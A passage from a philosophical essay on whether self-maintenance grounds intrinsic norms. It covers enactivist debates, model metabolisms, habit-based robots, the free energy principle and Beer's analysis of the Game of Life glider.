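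Adaptivity, a system's capacity to respond as it nears its limits, most clearly separates the cell from the other three. It is also the only feature in the table obviously connected to better and worse.

### Life as an extreme case

Virgo, who works on the origin of life, doubts that searching for a dividing line is worthwhile. In the abstract for a talk, *Enactivism and the Origins of Life*, Virgo treats life as an extreme case within a large class of physical things that also includes hurricanes and some sand dunes. Members of this class persist by using up energy from their surroundings, form distinct individuals and are precarious.

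Virgo defines precariousness differently from Di Paolo and Thompson. A structure is precarious if the conditions it needs to form differ from those it needs to last. The difference can be small or, as with a human being, enormous. Barandiaran and Egbert's model metabolism fits this definition because the food supply that keeps it running is not enough to start it from a trace of its own chemicals.

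Virgo's main illustration is a simulated chemical system with a food, U, and a catalyst, V, that makes more of itself:

U + 2V → 3V

Food flows in everywhere, and the catalyst, V, steadily decays. At suitable rates, V gathers into spots. Each spot uses up the food at its centre, more food diffuses in from around it, and some V diffuses out. A large disturbance destroys the spot, but after a small one it may settle in a new place.

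Virgo then adds another catalyst, W, which consumes V the way V consumes U. With the right settings, W forms a tail behind the spot, and the spot keeps moving away from it. The tail's direct effect on the spot is purely harmful, but by keeping the spot moving, it lets the pair survive in surroundings where a spot without a tail would die out. Virgo compares the tail to a brain, which also uses up resources.

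The simulation makes it plausible that lifelike organisation comes in degrees, but it does not follow that norms do. If they did, warm water would be slightly in a hurricane's interest, which few people on either side of the dispute would accept. If norms begin only at some point along the scale, Virgo's account needs the dividing line after all. The philosopher Lenny Moss raises the same choice, asking whether normativity can begin with the living cell or whether a thorough naturalist has to find its seeds throughout non-living nature.

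### A tree of metal beads

A lifeless thing that regulates itself would be an awkward case for the view that regulation sets the cell apart. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and other psychologists have studied one. They put metal beads in a dish with a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one experiment. After about 40 seconds, the beads join into a branching tree. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of energy and changes shape to get round obstacles. It also sweeps back and forth, collecting electric charge from the surface of the oil. The psychologists suggest that it follows a simple norm, "behave so as to persist".

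In 2025, researchers who compared three minimal models of normative behaviour doubted that a system's keeping itself going is enough to create a norm. By their standard, a system follows a norm only if it responds, at the time, to the difference between a better state and a worse one. Behaviour that helps only by luck or because of past natural selection does not qualify.

The bead tree responds to its situation, but perhaps not to what keeps it in existence. Its behaviour tends to increase the rate at which the system produces entropy, which is related to how fast energy flows through it. Some scientists hold that this tendency is a general principle for systems of this kind. If so, the tree's persistence may be a side effect. The tree and the pattern of charge on the oil change each other, but only the experimenters control the voltage. The researchers left open whether the tree steers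 the tendency enough for the behaviour to be its own.

They found the opposite weakness in Barandiaran and Egbert's model metabolism. Its chemistry determines which states are better but doesn't make the system seek food, so a modeller has to add that behaviour separately. Similarly, a lethal dose of radiation is bad for us whether or not we notice it, but we can't sense it, so it doesn't guide what we do.

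The remaining model is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that the anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed. Its catalysts make one another, and a by-product of their reactions assembles into a shell like that of a virus, which keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the reactions resume and build another. Each process stops the other from running to exhaustion, and Deacon thinks this mutual restraint distinguishes a purpose from drift towards equilibrium.

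The researchers granted that an autogen holds itself together but doubted that it could respond to finer differences between intact states. They also noted that Deacon uses selection to explain how the autogen came to have the right restraints, since molecular systems without them would not have lasted.

This comparison gives the best available explanation of why the cell qualifies. In at least some bacteria, the metabolism that determines what the cell needs also helps control where it swims. The flame and the hurricane have limits but no such control. The bead tree behaves flexibly, but it is uncertain how that behaviour is connected to its own limits. However, a difference in organisation still falls under steps 1 to 3.

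### Maturana's circle

Maturana thought that autopoiesis, an organism's production of itself, is a mechanism like any other, and that the organism has purposes only in an observer's description of it. *Beyond Control* (2026) reports that enactivists are still divided on this, with some regarding purposiveness as the core of their approach and others calling it a "pre-scientific crutch" that the mathematics of dynamical systems will eventually replace.

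Thompson contrasts living things, which determine themselves, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Villalobos and Ward use Maturana's ideas against him. Maturana held that nobody controls a machine in this sense. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers a change, but the recorder's structure determines what the change will be. Since this is true of every physical system, it can't distinguish the living ones. The point is fair, but it doesn't answer part of Thompson's contrast, because the tape recorder's owner still determines what counts as its working properly.

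Villalobos and Ward's main argument is that an animal's loop of sensing and moving is closed. It has no natural beginning or end, so, like a circle and unlike an arrow, it doesn't point anywhere. They suggest that we think of the loop as pointing towards the animal's surroundings because we watch it from there. In the same way, whether a moving object is approaching or receding depends on where the observer is.

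Selectivity does not give a system a purpose either. Water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag, and a chair's fabric responds to the sitter's weight but not to his hair colour. Villalobos and Ward conclude that if neither closure nor selectivity produces a purpose, enactivists must explain why the two together should. They allow that such an explanation may exist.

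The image of the circle fits sensing and moving better than it fits metabolism. A bacterium needs sugar to keep going, but the sugar would exist without it. Precariousness therefore gives the relation a direction that closure does not. But a flame depends on oxygen in the same one-sided way, so such dependence is not enough for purpose. Villalobos and Ward also deliberately leave out adaptivity, although enactivists had relied on it since 2005. A follower of Maturana would presumably call adaptivity just another mechanism.

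Barandiaran, who holds in *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017) that theories of autonomy provide a naturalistic account of norms, replies that maintaining something implies being able to fail at it. A stone just stays where it is, but a caretaker who maintains a building can do the job badly. The reply is awkward for Maturana because he and Varela used the word "maintain" themselves. In a passage that Virgo quotes, they describe an autopoietic machine's organisation as "the fundamental variable which it maintains constant".

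Barandiaran has shown that "maintain" implies a norm, but not that the word applies to a cell and not to a flame. Maturana's followers can drop the word and say instead that the network produces components which produce the network, until the process stops. This description leaves out nothing that a biochemist could measure, and under it "fail" means only "stop", which flames also do.

According to Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, a theory of biological function must allow a trait to operate and still count as malfunctioning, on grounds that are natural and not arbitrary. A heart with a leaking valve, for example, still pumps. Bare self-maintenance does not pass this test because it can fail only by stopping altogether, and then nothing is left for the failure to be bad for. Any norms that self-maintenance creates must therefore apply to a system that is still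 running.

### The pupil who adds two

Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that there are norms but object to the idea that a creature could have them on its own. Their argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a pupil how to add 2, using numbers below 1,000. The pupil then says that 1,000 plus 2 is 1,004. When the teacher corrects him, he protests that he did the same as before. He took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000", and all his earlier answers fit it. If acting on his own interpretation were enough for following a rule, he could never be wrong, because whatever seemed right to him would be right.

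Heras-Escribano and colleagues think enactivists put the bacterium in the pupil's position. On the enactivist account, sugar has whatever meaning the bacterium's own activity gives it, so any response would be correct by the bacterium's standard. People escape the difficulty because other people train and correct them. Once somebody has learned that what seems right may be wrong, she can follow rules on her own, as Robinson Crusoe could on his island. A two-year-old who repeats a swear word has not yet learned this, and on their view we cannot judge the child by that norm.

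But a bacterium differs from the pupil. If it swims towards a chemical it cannot digest, it starves, however it responds to the chemical. Because its metabolism is limited, what it does can differ from what would keep it alive, and no interpretation can remove that difference. Heras-Escribano and colleagues also require that the creature be able to realise that it has erred, which no bacterium can do. That is a reasonable condition for knowingly following a rule, but it is less clear why a creature should have to meet it before things can go badly for it.

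One of the three, de Pinedo García, has since changed his mind. In *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* (2020), he calls the earlier criticism "misplaced" for bacteria and other non-social creatures. He now thinks Wittgenstein was criticizing the idea of a rule that only one agent could ever follow, whereas another creature in a similar position could use the bacterium's strategy. A frog that catches no flies will die even if nobody sees it. A power surge, by contrast, is bad for a toaster only in the sense that its owner may have to replace it.

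De Pinedo García still denies that anyone discovers such norms as facts about the frog. He draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that "good" cannot mean "pleasurable", because it still makes sense to ask whether a certain pleasurable thing is good. A sceptic can similarly accept that sugar keeps a cell going and ask whether that is good for the cell. De Pinedo García concludes that evaluating is a different activity from describing. Even if a certain protein makes a pond better for a frog, calling the pond better is not the same as saying that it contains the protein.

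On this account, step 4 is a change from describing to evaluating, and no measurement requires that change. Yet de Pinedo García also insists that norms are not a convenient fiction we project onto the frog. If it is right to evaluate the world from the frog's side and wrong to do so from the toaster's, something about the frog presumably makes it right, and the obvious candidate is the way it keeps itself alive. He can keep the distinction between frog and toaster, but he does not explain what justifies it.

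### Growth and enjoyment

Even if step 4 is sound, Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, doubts that it provides enough. A norm of persistence is "proscriptive", meaning that it rules out states in which the system would break down but does not rank the others. Barrett asks how such a norm could account for enjoyment, creativity or growth.

Growth is the clearest difficulty for the view that keeping oneself going is enough to create a norm. A toddler who crawls quickly and safely gives up crawling to walk, even though she then falls many times a day. Maintaining her present organisation would be a reason to keep crawling. On Barrett's reading of Di Paolo, a living system aims only to restore the organisation it has, and the restored version sometimes happens to be an improvement. Barrett calls this "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change".

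The objection applies to habits as much as to metabolism. Barandiaran's rule, to behave so as to sustain one's capacity to behave, is also a norm of persistence. He could say that walking gives the toddler more ways of acting and so makes her network of habits harder to destroy. That may be true, but it treats her delight in walking as a way of protecting her habits, and toddlers don't seem to delight in walking for that reason.

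Enactivists have answered in several ways. Some point out that a person contains many self-maintaining organisations at once, and that their norms overlap and conflict. This explains why a person has varied norms, but each is still a norm of persistence. García and Barandiaran suggested in 2025 that a system might seek as much as possible of whatever supports its viability, not just enough to survive. Some safe states would then be better than others, but only because they are safer. Others follow Simondon and look for norms in the process by which an individual comes into being, but they have not yet said what those norms are.

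Barrett's objection therefore limits what self-maintenance can explain, but self-maintenance may still explain some norms. Starving can be bad for a bacterium even if the bacterium's norms don't explain why people like music.

### If the step fails

If keeping oneself going is not enough to create a norm, the consequences depend on why. If Maturana is right, neither a bacterium nor a network of habits has norms of its own. Biologists could still use metabolism to explain what cells do, and psychologists could still study how habits sustain themselves, but the question of which one creates norms would no longer arise. A program would have no norms of its own either, but its lack of a metabolism would no longer put it at a disadvantage to a bacterium in this respect.

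The 2015 argument from Wittgenstein, if correct, would have a more uneven effect. Jonas's bacterium would have no norms, but the cellist's wrong notes would still be wrong because she learned to play among people who correct one another. Many of the habit view's examples would still involve norms, but the view's explanation of those norms would be mistaken.

The step from self-maintenance to norms may also fail only because self-maintenance is not sufficient by itself. The flame and the hurricane are good evidence for this, and most enactivists already accept it, since they add adaptivity. Both views remain possible, depending on what is added. If the missing ingredient is the rebuilding of a body, the metabolic view is true by definition. If it is regulation by the same organisation that is at risk, a network of habits might qualify, provided that the network itself does the regulating rather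 than relying on the living body to do it.

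## Whether habits can have norms without a living body

In every animal that has habits, a living body does at least some of the regulating. It makes the animal hungry and tired, and it repairs the nerves and muscles that practice reshapes. Defenders of the habit view say that the norms of habits are not reducible to those of this body. That can mean any of three things:

1. The norms of habits differ in content from the norms of metabolism. A cellist can play out of tune while her body is in perfect health.
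2. The norms of habits could exist in something that does not metabolise, such as a robot made of metal and plastic.
3. The norms of habits could exist in something with no physical body at all, such as a program.

The claim about content does not support the other two. Lungs do not determine which notes a song has, yet for most of history nobody could sing it without them. It took a separate discovery to show that a loudspeaker can also produce the tune.

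Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran clearly assert the claim about content. Barandiaran adds psychiatric cases in which two personalities seem to share one body, so one organism may not mean one subject. But both personalities depend on the same metabolism, and *Sensorimotor Life* describes a person's habits as deeply interwoven with her biology. Di Paolo proposed robots that acquire habits, but such robots might only be models. He and Thompson also doubt that anyone can add precariousness to a system as a function.

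Egbert and Barandiaran go further and say that each habit of their simulated robot has a problem of its own, although nothing in the simulation metabolises. If they are right, habits can have something like a norm without a metabolism, and perhaps without a physical body.

It is less clear whether any habit theorist thinks a body is unnecessary. Barandiaran's loop of sensing and moving seems to require one, but he treats a simulation of the loop, in passing, as able to sustain the same brain patterns. His account therefore needs something that plays the part of a body, though it may not have to be physical.

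### Necessary in fact or in principle

Barandiaran distinguishes between life being necessary for minds in fact and being necessary in principle. Until the twentieth century, for example, only living things could play chess, but chess computers later showed that life was not necessary in principle. Similarly, animals have to be alive to think, but whether a robot would have to be alive too is a separate question. If it would, he says, it is unclear what metabolism would add to the way the robot senses and moves. A psychologist could accept that all her subjects need a metabolism and still study perception exactly as before.

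This is a good argument against anyone who thinks metabolism explains the details of skilled behaviour. Jonas's view was instead that metabolism makes it matter to a creature where it goes, and that a complete description of the creature's movements could leave this out. He never denied that the torpedo hits the ship, so he could agree that metabolism would add nothing to its steering.

Barandiaran can answer that a habit network's norms come from the limits beyond which the network falls apart, so metabolism changes the norms only if it changes those limits. This follows from the habit view, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects that view.

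Metabolism probably also affects the limits. Barandiaran himself describes hunger and thirst as disturbances that reach the web of habits from inside the organism. An animal that never got hungry would have different habits, and different things would threaten those habits. A designer could give a robot some substitute for hunger, but the substitute would then serve part of the function that a living body serves in animals.

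In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, Meincke (2018) criticises philosophers who say that robots cannot be agents because agency essentially requires metabolism. She accepts that they have identified important differences between organisms and existing robots. But she thinks they infer what agency could be from the examples of agency we know, and that neither evidence nor the concept of agency justifies this inference.

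She has a strong case on the evidence. All known organisms share a common ancestry, so the metabolising agents on Earth are closer to one observation than to billions. The conceptual part is harder because Jonas's argument does not rest on a sample. He argued that a thing whose parts persist when it is idle has nothing to lose. A counterexample would have to keep its parts and still have something of its own to lose. A robot's network of habits is a candidate, but assuming that it qualifies means assuming the habit view. If metabolism turned out to be unnecessary, it would follow only that a robot could be an agent, not that any robot is one.

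In 1999 the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy, as a program does while it runs. In the second, it must also store and budget energy for itself, which some robots might do. In the strongest, it must also use that energy to produce and maintain its own body. Boden argued that life requires metabolism in the strongest sense, which excludes both virtual creatures and ordinary robots. Her argument is about what counts as alive. Extending it to norms requires the premise that only living things can have norms, which the habit view puts in doubt.

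### What a machine would need

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask what kind of body a machine would need for its goals to be its own. They deny that engineers can simply install a system of values, citing, among other examples, a robot with two extra inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they represent hunger and thirst only to someone who knows the labels.

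Froese and Ziemke instead require the machine to have "constitutive autonomy", their name for operational closure under precarious conditions, and to be adaptive. They regard both as necessary but do not claim that together they are enough.

Froese and Ziemke use the same requirements to answer the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who had argued that the right kind of embodied robot is all we need to explain how a system responds to what is relevant. Wheeler divided the problem into acting fluidly within a familiar context and adapting to an open-ended range of new ones. Froese and Ziemke think constitutive autonomy would help with familiar contexts, because a self-producing system encounters its surroundings only as they bear on its own existence. They think adaptivity would help the system cope with new contexts.

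These requirements now look too demanding as conditions for flexible behaviour. Language models have no metabolism, yet they move between contexts far more freely than any robot of 2009. That supports Wheeler on behaviour but leaves open whether anything is relevant to the system itself, rather than to the task someone has given it.

Froese and Ziemke define constitutive autonomy more broadly than metabolism. To have it, a machine must generate its own identity "at some level of description", so the self-sustaining thing need not be the machine's body. They illustrate this with EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest biomass in its fuel cells. They regard the current system as a partnership between a robot and some microbes. If the microbes starve, the robot stops but remains intact.

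Froese and Ziemke then imagine a version of the robot that gathers enough biomass to keep itself going. Its foraging would feed the microbes, and the microbes would power the foraging, so each process would stop without the other. They suggest that the autonomous thing would then be the pattern of activity that the robot and its surroundings sustain together, not the robot itself.

This is very close to the habit view, but it isn't yet a case without metabolism, because the microbes are alive. If the robot instead ran on a solar panel and had to keep driving into the sunlight, driving and charging would support each other in the same way, and nothing in the loop would be alive. Anyone who accepts the pattern in the first robot as autonomous needs a reason to reject it in the second.

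Although Froese and Ziemke draw on Jonas, they leave open the possibility of intrinsic norms without metabolism. They say that researchers lack both the tools and the theory to recognise an autonomous system among patterns of behaviour, where there is no membrane to look for. It is not even clear what counts as a process once a model leaves out the physics of energy. They also acknowledge that their link between metabolism and meaning is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

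### Habits as a way round metabolism

Engineers have found it difficult to build a machine that physically produces itself. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take up the strategy of avoiding this difficulty by giving the machine self-sustaining habits. The problem in their title is how to build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They say the information in an ordinary computer means something only to the people who use it.

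Their solution relies on habits making some things relevant and others not. For someone who always drinks coffee on waking, an empty coffee tin matters in a way that an empty flour tin does not. She doesn't need to search through everything she knows to see this. Similarly, a robot with habits to sustain could assess a situation by whether it helped or hindered them. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that a robot's organisation of sensing and moving could ground its norms in much the same way as metabolism grounds an organism's, so they think habits could have norms without metabolism.

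They describe such an agent mathematically using the free energy principle, which Nave criticises. Roughly, free energy measures the mismatch between the sensory states a system expects and those it gets. The principle applies too broadly. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can synchronise, and a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion and reducing free energy, though nobody thinks the pendulums have norms.

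Kiverstein and colleagues therefore also require an adaptive agent to choose between courses of action according to the free energy it expects each to produce. A course of action is more attractive the better its likely results match the agent's preferences and the more the agent would learn from it. Both matter, because an agent that considered only its preferences might never discover a better source of food, and one that considered only learning might starve while exploring.

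Kiverstein and colleagues also sketch how to represent operational closure. Each process in a network has a statistical boundary, made up of the states through which the process and its surroundings affect each other. Process A supports process B if A's outputs keep B's inputs within the range B needs to continue. If B does the same for A, the two sustain each other. They present this informally and leave the detailed models to later research.

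Their main example is a simulated bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues published in 2020. The agent tumbles in new directions as long as it expects to learn enough from doing so, then runs when it expects that to take it towards more food. It climbs the food gradient at least some of the time.

The simulation is a good example of flexible choice, but an odd one for the norms of habits. Swimming towards food is the standard example of a metabolic norm, yet the simulated food does not help keep the agent in existence. Kiverstein and colleagues also do not show that the agent's preference for food comes from a habit that it would otherwise lose. They suggest that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could be an intrinsic norm. But the same imperative would apply to every agent of this kind, and what counts as success would still depend on the agent's preferences. If a modeller supplied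 those preferences, at least part of the norm would be derived.

Two groups of critics think the mathematics is unsuitable anyway. Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that a system which keeps returning to the same set of states forgets its history, whereas an organism's history shapes what it becomes. Aguilera and three co-authors argued in 2021 that the equations fit only systems that interact symmetrically with their surroundings, whereas an agent has to modulate that interaction. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealisations, and that a real system can depart from them for a while and still fit them on average. The equations may therefore still work as an approximate description. But the critics locate agency in those departures, so an average that smooths them out could miss what makes the system an agent.

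Kiverstein and colleagues end by questioning whether the simulated bacterium has norms at all. It has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, so it may only be a model of an agent with norms. They leave open whether norms could exist without a physical body.

Froese, who co-wrote the proposal, had already raised one of the main objections to it. He and Shigeru Taguchi argued in 2019 that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, because the equations already determine everything the agent does. This objection seems too broad, since it would also rule out norms in bacteria if the physical world turned out to be deterministic. Adding randomness does not obviously help either, because using a random number generator doesn't give a program anything to lose.

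### Agents that are not alive as wholes

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2025) looks for agents that are not organisms. The 2009 definition of agency requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and she points out that none of these refers to life. She then considers two kinds of system that have living parts but are not alive as wholes.

One kind consists of a person and a device. Blind people can use equipment that turns camera images into patterns of touch. The user's movements change the patterns, and the patterns guide her next movements, so continuously that it is hard to say where one process stops and the other starts. Tomczyk argues that the person and the device together can meet all three conditions.

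The other kind is a group. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a social system consists of communications, not people. One communication gives rise to another, and the system itself determines what counts as a communication within it. John Mingers objected that groups do not produce their members, who can also leave or belong to several groups at once. He added that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from the people who make them. Tomczyk also draws on Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, which puts pressure on everyone in it to wait their turn. No member could exert that pressure alone, and nobody outside the queue needs to impose the rule.

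Tomczyk concludes that certain groups are autonomous agents, and that biological life is therefore not necessary for agency. The examples suggest only that whatever has the norms need not itself be an organism. But a system that is not alive as a whole is very different from one with no living parts. For example, a row of mannequins is not a queue, and a camera on an empty chair is not trying to find the door. Tomczyk acknowledges that the living parts are directly responsible for meeting the conditions of asymmetry and normativity. Defenders of the metabolic view can accept all these examples and still say that the norms depend on what the living members need.

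It is also hard to say where such a system ends. Fred Cummins returned to the example of the mother cat warming her kitten. If an observer treats the cat family as one system, the warming is something the system does for itself. Tomczyk accepts that an observer's purposes help determine a system's boundaries. This makes agents easier to find, but Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde included individuality in their definition so that the boundary would not depend on an observer. If a researcher can choose whether the agent is the user or the user plus her camera, then whose norm it is depends partly on the researcher.

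Tomczyk ends by suggesting that someone may one day create an artificial agent that works like an organism without being biologically alive. Whether such an agent could challenge the metabolic view depends on whether "works like" includes rebuilding its own body, because a machine that did so would already have needs on that view. Only a machine that did everything else an organism does, without rebuilding itself, could be a counterexample to Jonas, and we can't tell from groups or from people with devices whether such a machine is possible.

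### Who wrote the rule

Tomczyk adds that nobody could fully and directly design an artificial agent, because it would need considerable freedom to produce and maintain itself. This is relevant to the objection that a programmer wrote the rule by which Egbert and Barandiaran's robots form habits. If the habits have norms only because of that rule, the norms would seem to derive from the programmer, just as a thermostat's derive from its designer.

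The reply is that the rule does not fix which habits form or what threatens them, and the robots with different senses support this. Comparing the habits with a robot whose norm is plainly derived helps show how far the reply goes. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stop nor fall off the edge. Froese and Ziemke add the condition that it must stay on one half of the table. When it crosses the middle, it has failed by the new standard, but nothing has changed for the robot. The experimenter could drop the condition and the robot would carry on as before.

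A habit is different, because crossing its limits ends the habit itself, regardless of what the programmer wanted.

Another of Di Paolo's robots falls between these two. He used simulated evolution to produce robots that moved towards lights and whose artificial neurons kept their activity within a set range. When a neuron left the range, its connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots at first turned away from the light, which pushed their neurons out of range. Their connections then began to change, and some robots eventually approached the light again. Nobody had programmed them to recover from swapped sensors. But Di Paolo had imposed the range, and a neuron outside it does not die. As Froese and Ziemke note, a robot might also get its neurons back into range without returning to the light.

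So the reply to the objection is partly right. The programmer did not write the particular standards of each habit, but did write the general rule that repetition makes a pattern last. Under the opposite rule, repetition would weaken a pattern, and the robot would have no habits.

The same is true of people, up to a point. A cellist did not choose to have a nervous system that practice can change. Her genes helped to build it, and her parents may have chosen the cello when she was five and carefully designed her practice routine. Her wrong notes can still be mistakes by her own standard. Whether they are depends on what sustains her playing now, as with the phone-checking habit that a company set out to create.

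An even closer comparison is a bacterium that can no longer make a certain amino acid because biologists have disabled a gene, and so has to get it from its surroundings. The biologists designed this need, perhaps for their own convenience, but the bacterium cannot grow without the amino acid, whatever they want. A norm can therefore be intrinsic even if someone created it deliberately.

For this reason, Froese and Ziemke ask too much when they say that the designer must have no direct influence. Their own examples do not meet that standard. They praise a simulated cell by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki, who added three rules to an earlier model about how pieces of the membrane join, leave and move. The cell then drifted towards higher concentrations of the material it was made from, because its membrane broke and re-formed more often on the side facing away from those concentrations.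 Froese and Ziemke call this a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, because the researchers had changed the conditions under which the cell formed instead of programming the behaviour. This distinction is sensible, and it allows designers a good deal of influence.

The robot's rule still differs from a person's genes, because the robot's habits do nothing to maintain the rule that strengthens them. The rule would remain even if all the habits disappeared. The bacterium, by contrast, copies and repairs the altered DNA that gives it its new need, and the cellist's habits of eating and sleeping help keep alive the brain that makes her other habits possible. This difference matters more than the fact that a programmer wrote the rule.

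One could try to build a robot without this weakness. Suppose its learning rule were stored in a memory that fades when the power runs out, and it could get power only through habits it had acquired. If those habits broke down, it would lose the ability to form any others. Such a robot would budget its energy, so it would metabolise in Boden's intermediate sense, but it would not build its own body. Its habits would still help preserve the rule they depend on. A defender of the metabolic view would have to explain why rebuilding matter should count for more than preserving that rule. A defender of the habit view would have to explain why losing the rule matters if someone can reload it from a copy.

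## Whether anything in a running program can be at risk

"At risk" covers several conditions, and it is hard to see what a program could have to lose if someone can restore anything in software from a copy. Most programs are also too complicated for anyone to tell which of these conditions apply. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has spent some twenty years studying a much simpler case, a small moving pattern called a glider. His first study of it, *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), examined it in terms of autopoiesis, or self-production.

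### A pattern that moves by remaking itself

The glider belongs to the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. The game has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and all the cells change together at every step. A cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, by rules that *Biological arrow of time* (2024) lists as deaths, survivals and births:

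- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Row numbers increase downwards and column numbers increase to the right. The table shows how a glider develops from five live cells, and how the same pattern develops without the cell at (0,1).

| Step | Glider left alone | Without (0,1) |
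|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,1), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) |
| 1 | (1,0), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (3,1) | (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (3,1) |
| 2 | (1,2), (2,0), (2,2), (3,1), (3,2) | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (3,1), (3,2) |
| 3 | (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) | (1,1), (1,2), (2,0), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) |
| 4 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3) | No further change |

After four steps the glider regains its original shape, one cell further down and one further right. No cell that was live at the start has stayed live throughout, so the form has outlasted its first components, as Jonas said an organism's form does. He might still have called the glider a wave, because the cells stay where they are while the pattern travels.

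In the second column, the missing cell makes a difference only at step 1. It would have died then anyway, since it had just one live neighbour, but it would also have been one of the three live neighbours that bring (1,0) to life. Without that birth, the pattern turns into a "beehive", a ring of six live cells around two dead ones. Each of the six has two live neighbours, so the beehive stays as it is unless something hits it.

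A glider's five live cells change in the right way only if the seventeen cells bordering them are dead, so Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, counts all 22 as the glider and treats the dead ones as its boundary. Another 24 cells surround those, with about 16.8 million possible combinations of live and dead cells. Beer tried every combination on each of the two shapes a glider alternates between, a "wedge" and a "rocket". The combinations destroyed the wedge in 99.57 per cent of cases and the rocket in 99.87 per cent.

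### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to analyze precariousness, distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility.

A system as a whole has systemic fragility if it can fall apart into something more basic that continues without it. The glider has this fragility because the grid remains when the glider is gone. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul argue in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* that nothing can have limits of its own without it. A video-game character with a health counter usually lacks it, because the programmer defines the character as a single object, which the program deletes when the counter reaches zero. The character never falls apart into anything more basic.

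A system has processual fragility if its individual processes stop when other processes do not supply what they need. In the glider, a process is a birth, death or survival at a particular place in the pattern. The birth at (1,0), for instance, needs live cells at (0,1), (2,0) and (2,1). Beer and colleagues mapped the whole network, allowing for different surroundings, and found 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. All but 32 of the processes help to sustain others, and those 32 involve "waste", cells that the glider sheds as it moves. So the glider also has processual fragility, which is the kind of fragility closest to Di Paolo and Thompson's test for precariousness.

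A system is thermodynamically fragile if its organisation would run down without a flow of energy or matter. An ordinary glider is not, since it can cross an empty grid for ever with no supply of either. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer notes that self-producing systems in a more realistic physics would need such a flow. As a first step towards such a physics, Beer changed the game so that something outside it keeps a chosen cell live. Some patterns that would collapse under the usual rules then keep their shape around that cell. These patterns depend on an outside source of order, but they do not use anything up.

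Beer and Di Paolo conclude that each kind of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge. Only the emergent aspects can disintegrate if they are not maintained. In the Game of Life, the cells and the rules are hardwired, and gliders emerge. A bacterium also depends on things it does not maintain, such as the existence of carbon atoms, but it has to make its own proteins and membrane. Asking whether a program is precarious therefore makes sense only after specifying which of its aspects are hardwired.

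A program can contain a variable that shrinks unless other parts of the program top it up, but the programmer decides what happens when it reaches zero. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) write in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* that most computer models of cells work the same way. In one detailed model of *E. coli*, the cell counts as dead when a hole in its wall exceeds a critical size that the modellers specified.

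Beer and colleagues worked out the glider's limits, which nobody had specified, from the network of processes. They considered the glider and two rings of cells around it, 78 cells in all. For every arrangement in which the glider lasts another step, there are about 785 in which it does not. A glider that lasts one more step may not last much longer. A glider in its wedge form survives the first step in 72,440 of the possible surroundings, but if the rest of the grid is empty and the game then runs undisturbed, it is still a glider after ten steps in only 2,241 of them. Most of the others resemble the terminal region in Barandiaran and Egbert's model metabolism, except that someone who changed the grid quickly enough could still save the glider.

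A program can therefore contain limits that nobody put there, but they depend partly on the observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as lost if anything disrupts its organisation at all, and they acknowledge that the limits would change if they counted a glider that re-formed immediately as having survived.

### Whether the glider lost anything

Suppose someone switches off the cell at (0,1) while a glider is crossing the grid, and three steps later the glider has become a beehive. The grid now has six live cells instead of five, and the beehive will last as long as the glider would have. Gliders can carry information across the grid, and people have used them to build working computers inside the Game of Life. Someone who was using this glider as a signal would therefore consider the change a fault. But that standard is the user's, so it is a derived norm.

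The glider's organisation has disappeared by step 3, so no glider is left to be worse off. If the loss was bad for it, something about its situation before the loss must have been bad. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* calls surroundings that preserve a glider "good" for it and surroundings that destroy it "bad", and the quotation marks are the paper's own. Di Paolo's objection that autopoiesis separates only surviving from disintegrating applies here too.

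Beer replies that the glider's organisation already makes some of its states safer than others, and that surroundings that do not destroy a glider can still change its state. A glider in the wedge state survives about three times as many surroundings as one in the rocket state, and some surroundings that only turn a wedge will destroy a rocket. For Beer, these differences implicitly amount to different valuations of the glider's situation, so adaptivity may be unnecessary as a separate ingredient.

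This shows that a glider can be in more or less danger, but so can a flame. Adaptivity depends on whether the danger affects what the glider does, and an undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket at every step, however risky the next rocket will be. Beer and colleagues also point out that the glider is sensitive only to the inner of the two rings of cells, although the outer one helps determine whether it survives.

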